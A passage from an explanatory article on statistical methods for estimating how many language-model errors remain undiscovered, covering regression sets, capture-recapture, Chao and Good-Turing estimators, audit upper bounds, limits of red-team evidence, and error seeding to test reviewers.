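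Removing those examples altogether is riskier because old errors can return. Invented tool results, for example, tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A developer who had deleted the examples would have no easy way to notice if the error came back, and a detector retrained without them might stop reporting that kind of error, as one version of CriticGPT did with bugs that were rare in its training data. Replacing the examples would also take a lot of work if the error returned only rarely.

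Retired examples are therefore worth keeping as a separately scored test, which software developers call a regression test. Testing the model requires saving the prompts and sampling new answers. If none of 300 such prompts produces the old error, the failure rate on prompts like these is probably below 1%. Testing a detector requires saving the wrong answers too. With 50 examples of one kind of error and a recall near 90%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large drop in recall.

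Each example should include the name and version of the model that produced it, the prompt, the date and how the error was found. Tang and colleagues could split their nine collections by model generation only because they knew which model had written each summary.

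## Estimating the errors that no source has found

A source's records contain only the errors it caught, so a developer can't count the missing ones but can estimate them from patterns in the records. If two sources keep finding the same errors, there may be few others, and if many kinds of error have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. Statisticians have built formulas on both patterns, originally to estimate numbers of animals and later to estimate numbers of software bugs.

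The number of undiscovered errors matters when deciding whether to keep searching. Geer (2015) discusses methods for estimating how many security flaws remain undiscovered and asks whether flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but barely changes its safety if it has six thousand.

### Overlap between sources

In capture-recapture, biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carries marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of the population. For errors, one source's finds take the place of the marked animals:

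estimated total = found by first source × found by second source / found by both

Suppose user reports contain 60 kinds of error, an audit contains 50, and 20 kinds appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20, or 150 kinds. The developer knows of 90 (60 + 50 − 20), so about 60 have not been found.

The formula assumes that the sources are independent and that each source is equally likely to catch any kind of error. If both sources favor easy errors and share 40 kinds, the estimate falls to 75. The developer already knows 70 of those, so the search looks almost finished even though the total could still be 150. The same counts would arise if there were 75 easy kinds, of which reports caught 80% and the audit two-thirds, and another 75 kinds that neither could catch. Using two language models as reviewers is likely to make the estimate too low in this way, because models' errors are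 correlated. Using sources that search in different places makes the estimate too high. If a red team and user reports shared only 5 kinds, the same formula would give 600.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on software requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. For four or more inspectors, the paper recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

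Small counts can also mislead. In *Context Engineering* (2026), which covers work done with AI tools, one reviewer found no defects and another found 12. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero, so the paper uses Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. The result is 1 × 13 / 1 − 1, or 12, which implies that the second reviewer found every defect. Chapman's version is more informative when the overlap is larger. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used two classifiers that flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common. The estimated total was 91, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104, but the paper warns that this is too low if the classifiers tend to flag the same markets.

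### Defects that four reviewers missed

For more than two reviewers, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses the number of defects that exactly one reviewer found (f₁) and the number that exactly two found (f₂):

missed by everyone ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If reviewers rarely find the same defect twice, they have probably missed many. An estimate of the number missed, based on this overlap, is a minimum because some defects are harder to find than others, as *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) explains.

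*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) provides suitable counts but doesn't make this estimate. Two to four language models independently reviewed each of 18 pieces of work by one software team, and a person reconciled their findings into a list of 154 confirmed defects. Of these, 87 were found by only one model, 43 by two, 10 by three and 14 by four. Chao's formula estimates the number of missed defects as 87² / (2 × 43), or about 88.

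That figure is too high for so few reviewers. The standard correction for k reviewers multiplies it by (k − 1) / k, which gives 44 to 66 missing defects. The models together would have found 70% to 78% of all defects. Stone measured GPT-5.5's recall as 59.5% of the confirmed defects, which would fall to about 42% to 46% of all defects if the missing ones were spread evenly.

False alarms can push the estimate up, because a false alarm usually comes from only one model and so adds to f₁, which the formula squares. The person checked only some of the findings against the code. If 10 of the 87 were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimate by more than a fifth.

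### Kinds of error seen only once

A single random audit can also give estimates. Suppose it finds 200 errors of 40 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once, five appear twice, three appear three times, two appear four times, and the rest appear more often. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes three questions about such data.

| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the next error to be of a new kind? | f₁ / n | 6% |
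| How many new kinds will the next 100 errors contain? | f₁/2 − f₂/4 + f₃/8 − f₄/16 + … | About 5 |
| How many kinds remain unseen? | At least f₁² / (2 × f₂) | At least 14 |

The first formula is the Good-Turing estimate. It works because the next error is in much the same position as one removed at random from the 200, and the chance that the removed error's kind is absent from the other 199 is 12 in 200. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of kinds. Under that guarantee, the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence for 200 errors, and within about 5 points for 10,000. The estimate is usually much closer than this.

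The second formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, works only if the next search is no larger than the first. For a search three times as large, it multiplies the number of kinds seen k times by 3^k, so a single kind seen six times would subtract 729 from the prediction. Eriksson derives prediction intervals for the short-range formula and proposes another estimator for somewhat larger searches. Forecasts for still larger searches need an assumption about how common the rare kinds are.

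Eriksson's long-range method assumes a power law and predicts S × [g^(f₁/S) − 1] new kinds, where S is the number of kinds seen so far and g is how many times larger the collection becomes. In the example, going from 200 errors to 20,000 would reveal about 119 new kinds. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) instead proposes that the number of failure modes in a language-model application grows at most logarithmically. A logarithmic curve that predicted as many new kinds as the power law for the first doubling of the collection would predict only about 61 by 20,000 errors. According to the paper, nobody has yet done the necessary test of counting the kinds in increasingly large samples from the same application.

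All these formulas also assume independent draws. Eriksson's example is butterflies, which cluster by species and habitat, so treating each day of collecting as an independent draw is safer than treating each butterfly as one. Similarly, a model may repeat an error several times in one conversation, which makes a rare kind look common and lowers f₁. Counting each kind once per conversation avoids this. The attackers that Tava trained are a harder case because they increasingly repeated a few successful approaches. Their later attacks might contain few kinds seen only once, even though many other approaches would work.

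### How finely to divide the errors

Someone has to decide which errors count as the same kind. Wrong dates could be one kind, or wrong birth dates and wrong publication dates could be two. This choice can greatly change the estimate, as these invented counts for the same 200 errors show.

| Way of sorting | Kinds | Seen once | Chance that the next error is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 12 | 1 | 0.5% |
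| Medium | 40 | 12 | 6% |
| Narrow | 130 | 90 | 45% |
| Every error its own kind | 200 | 200 | 100% |

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a similar effect with readings from wearable motion sensors. The researchers sorted 1,533 readings by activity, then added the sensor's tilt, and then the intensity of movement. The number of categories rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the estimated share of use that falls in categories with too few examples rose with it.

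Two labeled errors can reasonably count as one kind if training a detector on examples of one helps it catch the other. For example, wrong birth dates and wrong publication dates can be grouped together if training on the first also teaches the detector to catch the second. A developer should define the categories before counting, because otherwise they could easily merge kinds until the estimate looked reassuring.

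### The chance that a user meets a new defect

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the Good-Turing formula to software releases. They treat each user's encounter with a defect during testing as one observation, so defects that affect more people carry more weight. They argue that the share of encounters involving a defect seen only once is a cautious estimate of the risk from undiscovered defects. Some defects seen once are known defects that few testers happened to meet, but the formula counts them all as signs of unknown ones.

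They tested this on simulated software with 20 equally common bugs.

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true risk | Samples where the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

The estimate is therefore an upper bound only on average. With 25 encounters, it was below the true risk in 47% of samples, and a developer has only one sample. The paper suggests adding a margin for sampling error.

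The formula also gives a rate per error, so a language-model developer would have to multiply it by the share of answers that are wrong. If 2% of answers are wrong and 6% of errors are of a new kind, about 0.12% of answers contain a new kind of error. Someone who read 100 answers would have an 11% chance of seeing at least one.

Ordinary complaints can't supply the counts. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that most defects in public bug archives have one report, no matter how many people ran into them, and recommend automatic records such as crash logs. Wrong answers from a language model seldom crash anything, so the closest equivalent to a crash log is a random audit. The estimate also gives a cosmetic fault as much weight as a dangerous one.

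Researchers have made few such estimates for language-model errors. *STADS* (2018) introduced the idea to software testing, using it to judge the risk that remained after a tool had tested a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Such a tool can sort the inputs into kinds automatically by recording the path each one takes through the code, but a person or a model has to sort errors in prose.

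Some projects have applied the same statistics to other properties of language models. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimated how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed. They note that the estimate covers only what their sampling methods could eventually find. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many theorems models know. ChatGPT-4o named 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems. With laws, lemmas and similar results included, it named 974 of an estimated 2,410. Their method discards made-up theorems, but a developer could instead sort these by kind and count them to estimate how many kinds remain unseen.

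### When the checks find nothing

A severe error may be so rare that an audit finds no examples. If the error occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean checks, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

If 10,000 checked replies contain no severe errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03%. A service that sent 100 million replies a day could still be sending up to 30,000 severe errors a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million checks that found no severe errors, which would cost $150 million at $50 each. Replaying old conversations makes checks cheaper, but it can also miss misbehavior that is rare relative to the sample size.

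The limit assumes that a checker would recognize the error. If checkers recognize only a fraction r of such errors (their recall), the limit becomes 3 / (n × r). At the 17% recall of a typical first reader in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, the limit after 10,000 clean checks is still 0.18%. If checkers can't recognize that kind of error, clean checks provide no limit. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for counting records that match a description, and its limit similarly holds only if matching records don't score below the system's cutoff.

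Red-team results can't set an upper limit on the error rate in ordinary use, because the prompts aren't a random sample of what users send. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, that would put its rate of harmful answers below 0.57% on prompts of that kind. Prompts in AdvBench and another attack collection were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user requests. The prompts in these collections may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

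Even the 0.57% limit is too low if many prompts are variations on the same idea. If related prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2%. When an attacker adapts each attempt to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

A failed campaign can be good evidence that a model is safe if the campaign would probably have succeeded against an unsafe one. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, Kaur recommends running the campaign on a model known to have the flaw.

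Some severe failures require several things to go wrong. Testing each one separately and multiplying the limits can make such a failure look too rare, because they may go wrong together. Suppose an agent causes harm only if it passes three stages, and it never passes any stage in 300 tests of each. Each stage has a limit of 1%, and multiplying the three gives one in a million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a limit that allows for the stages being passed together. It depends on the total number of tests, and for these 900 it is about 0.33%, the same as if the whole sequence had been tested 900 times.

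Prompts that cause no failures in testing can also have very different failure rates. A prompt that causes a failure 5% of the time has a 60% chance of causing none in 10 tries. Another 100 tries would almost certainly expose it, but would have only a 1% chance of exposing a prompt that causes a failure once in 10,000 tries. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore uses the first results across many prompts to predict which apparently safe ones are worth testing more.

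### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Error seeding estimates how many errors reviewers miss by mixing in errors whose locations the developer already knows. If reviewers catch the same share of real and planted errors, then

estimated real errors = real errors caught × errors planted / planted errors caught

Suppose a developer plants 50 errors in a set of answers, and reviewers catch 40 of them along with 60 real ones. The reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors, so if they caught the same share of the real ones, there are 75 real errors and 15 are still unfound. If they caught only half of the real errors, there are 120 and 60 are still unfound.

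Briand and colleagues trace seeding to a proposal by Mills for software testing, and cite an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. Mahmud's hardware reviewers likewise missed real bugs more often than injected ones. Seeding with errors that are easier to find overestimates the share of real errors that reviewers catch and underestimates how many remain.

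Planting too many errors can instead make the estimate too high. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws when a file contains several. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of flaws that were alone in a file but only 39% when there were nine. If a developer planted nine flaws per file, but the real ones occurred singly and the model found 60 of them, the developer would estimate about 155 real flaws instead of 66.

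A developer can reduce both problems by planting errors that models made in ordinary use, about as densely as they normally occur. If an answer has a confirmed error, the developer only has to return the original answer to the review queue without its label. The estimate will probably still be too low, because the developer can only reuse errors that someone has already noticed.
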